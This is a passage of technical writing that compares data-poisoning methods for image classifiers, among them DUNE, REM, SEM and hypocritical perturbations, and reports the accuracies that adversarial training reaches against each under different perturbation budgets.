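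Their own poison, DUNE, combines ordinary class-targeted perturbations with a slight shift in the brightness of each colour channel that differs by class. They limit the shift by visual similarity measures instead of the $\ell_\infty$ budget. Adversarial training reached 24.96 per cent on the full poison and 78.91 per cent on the class-targeted perturbations alone, so the colour shift accounts for nearly all of the resistance. Diffusion purification still recovered 57.49 per cent.

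Tao and colleagues had already shown how much adversarial training depends on which changes the adversary may make. They used pictures with a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. Both predict the label, but ordinary networks learn only the digit. Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training with a limit of 0.3 on every pixel, without success. Tao and colleagues instead let the adversary change the digit completely but not the photograph. When they randomised the digits at test time, a VGG-16 trained this way scored 91.2 per cent, compared with 51.6 per cent under the earlier method.

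Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on which changes are permitted. A colour tint that people ignore can be robust under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and adversarial training with that budget will let the network rely on it.

Some poisons can also withstand adversarial training if the trainer sets the budget too low. Robust error-minimising noise (REM) and a later version, SEM, keep the training loss low even after an adversary has perturbed the pictures. With a ResNet-18, Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracies of 59.12 per cent for REM and 32.43 per cent for SEM under adversarial training, against 69.72 per cent for ordinary error-minimising noise. With a VGG-19, all three were between 63 and 66 per cent. Zhu, Miao and colleagues report that REM and SEM work only while the trainer's budget is less than half of the poison's. Tao and colleagues also found that a budget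 of about half the poison's was enough to defend against poisoning.

Hypocritical perturbations, which strengthen the faint features of a picture's own class, exploit a different gap, since the theorem guarantees clean accuracy but not resistance to attack. Adversarial training on such data gave 86.74 per cent clean accuracy, slightly more than the 85.18 per cent from training on clean data. But the strengthened features can be too strong for the adversary to reverse during training, so the network keeps using them, even though an attacker can still reverse them in ordinary photographs. With 30,000 faint features in the two-class model, the formulas give such a classifier 97.7 per cent accuracy on clean data and about 15 per cent under attack. To guarantee resistance as well, the trainer would need a budget of $2\varepsilon$, because an attacked test image can be that far from its poisoned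 counterpart.

A poison that stays within the budget can still try to raise the ceiling by weakening robust features, though it can't reverse them. The adversary in training then weakens those features further. Zhu, Miao and colleagues mention a poison based on entangled features, ENTF, that makes adversarial training less effective. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that adversarial training on another poison reached 74.5 per cent accuracy, 21.5 points below training on the original pictures, and calls the resulting model largely unusable. That comparison overstates the poison's effect, because adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean data, by more than nine points in the CIFAR-10 experiments by Tao and colleagues.
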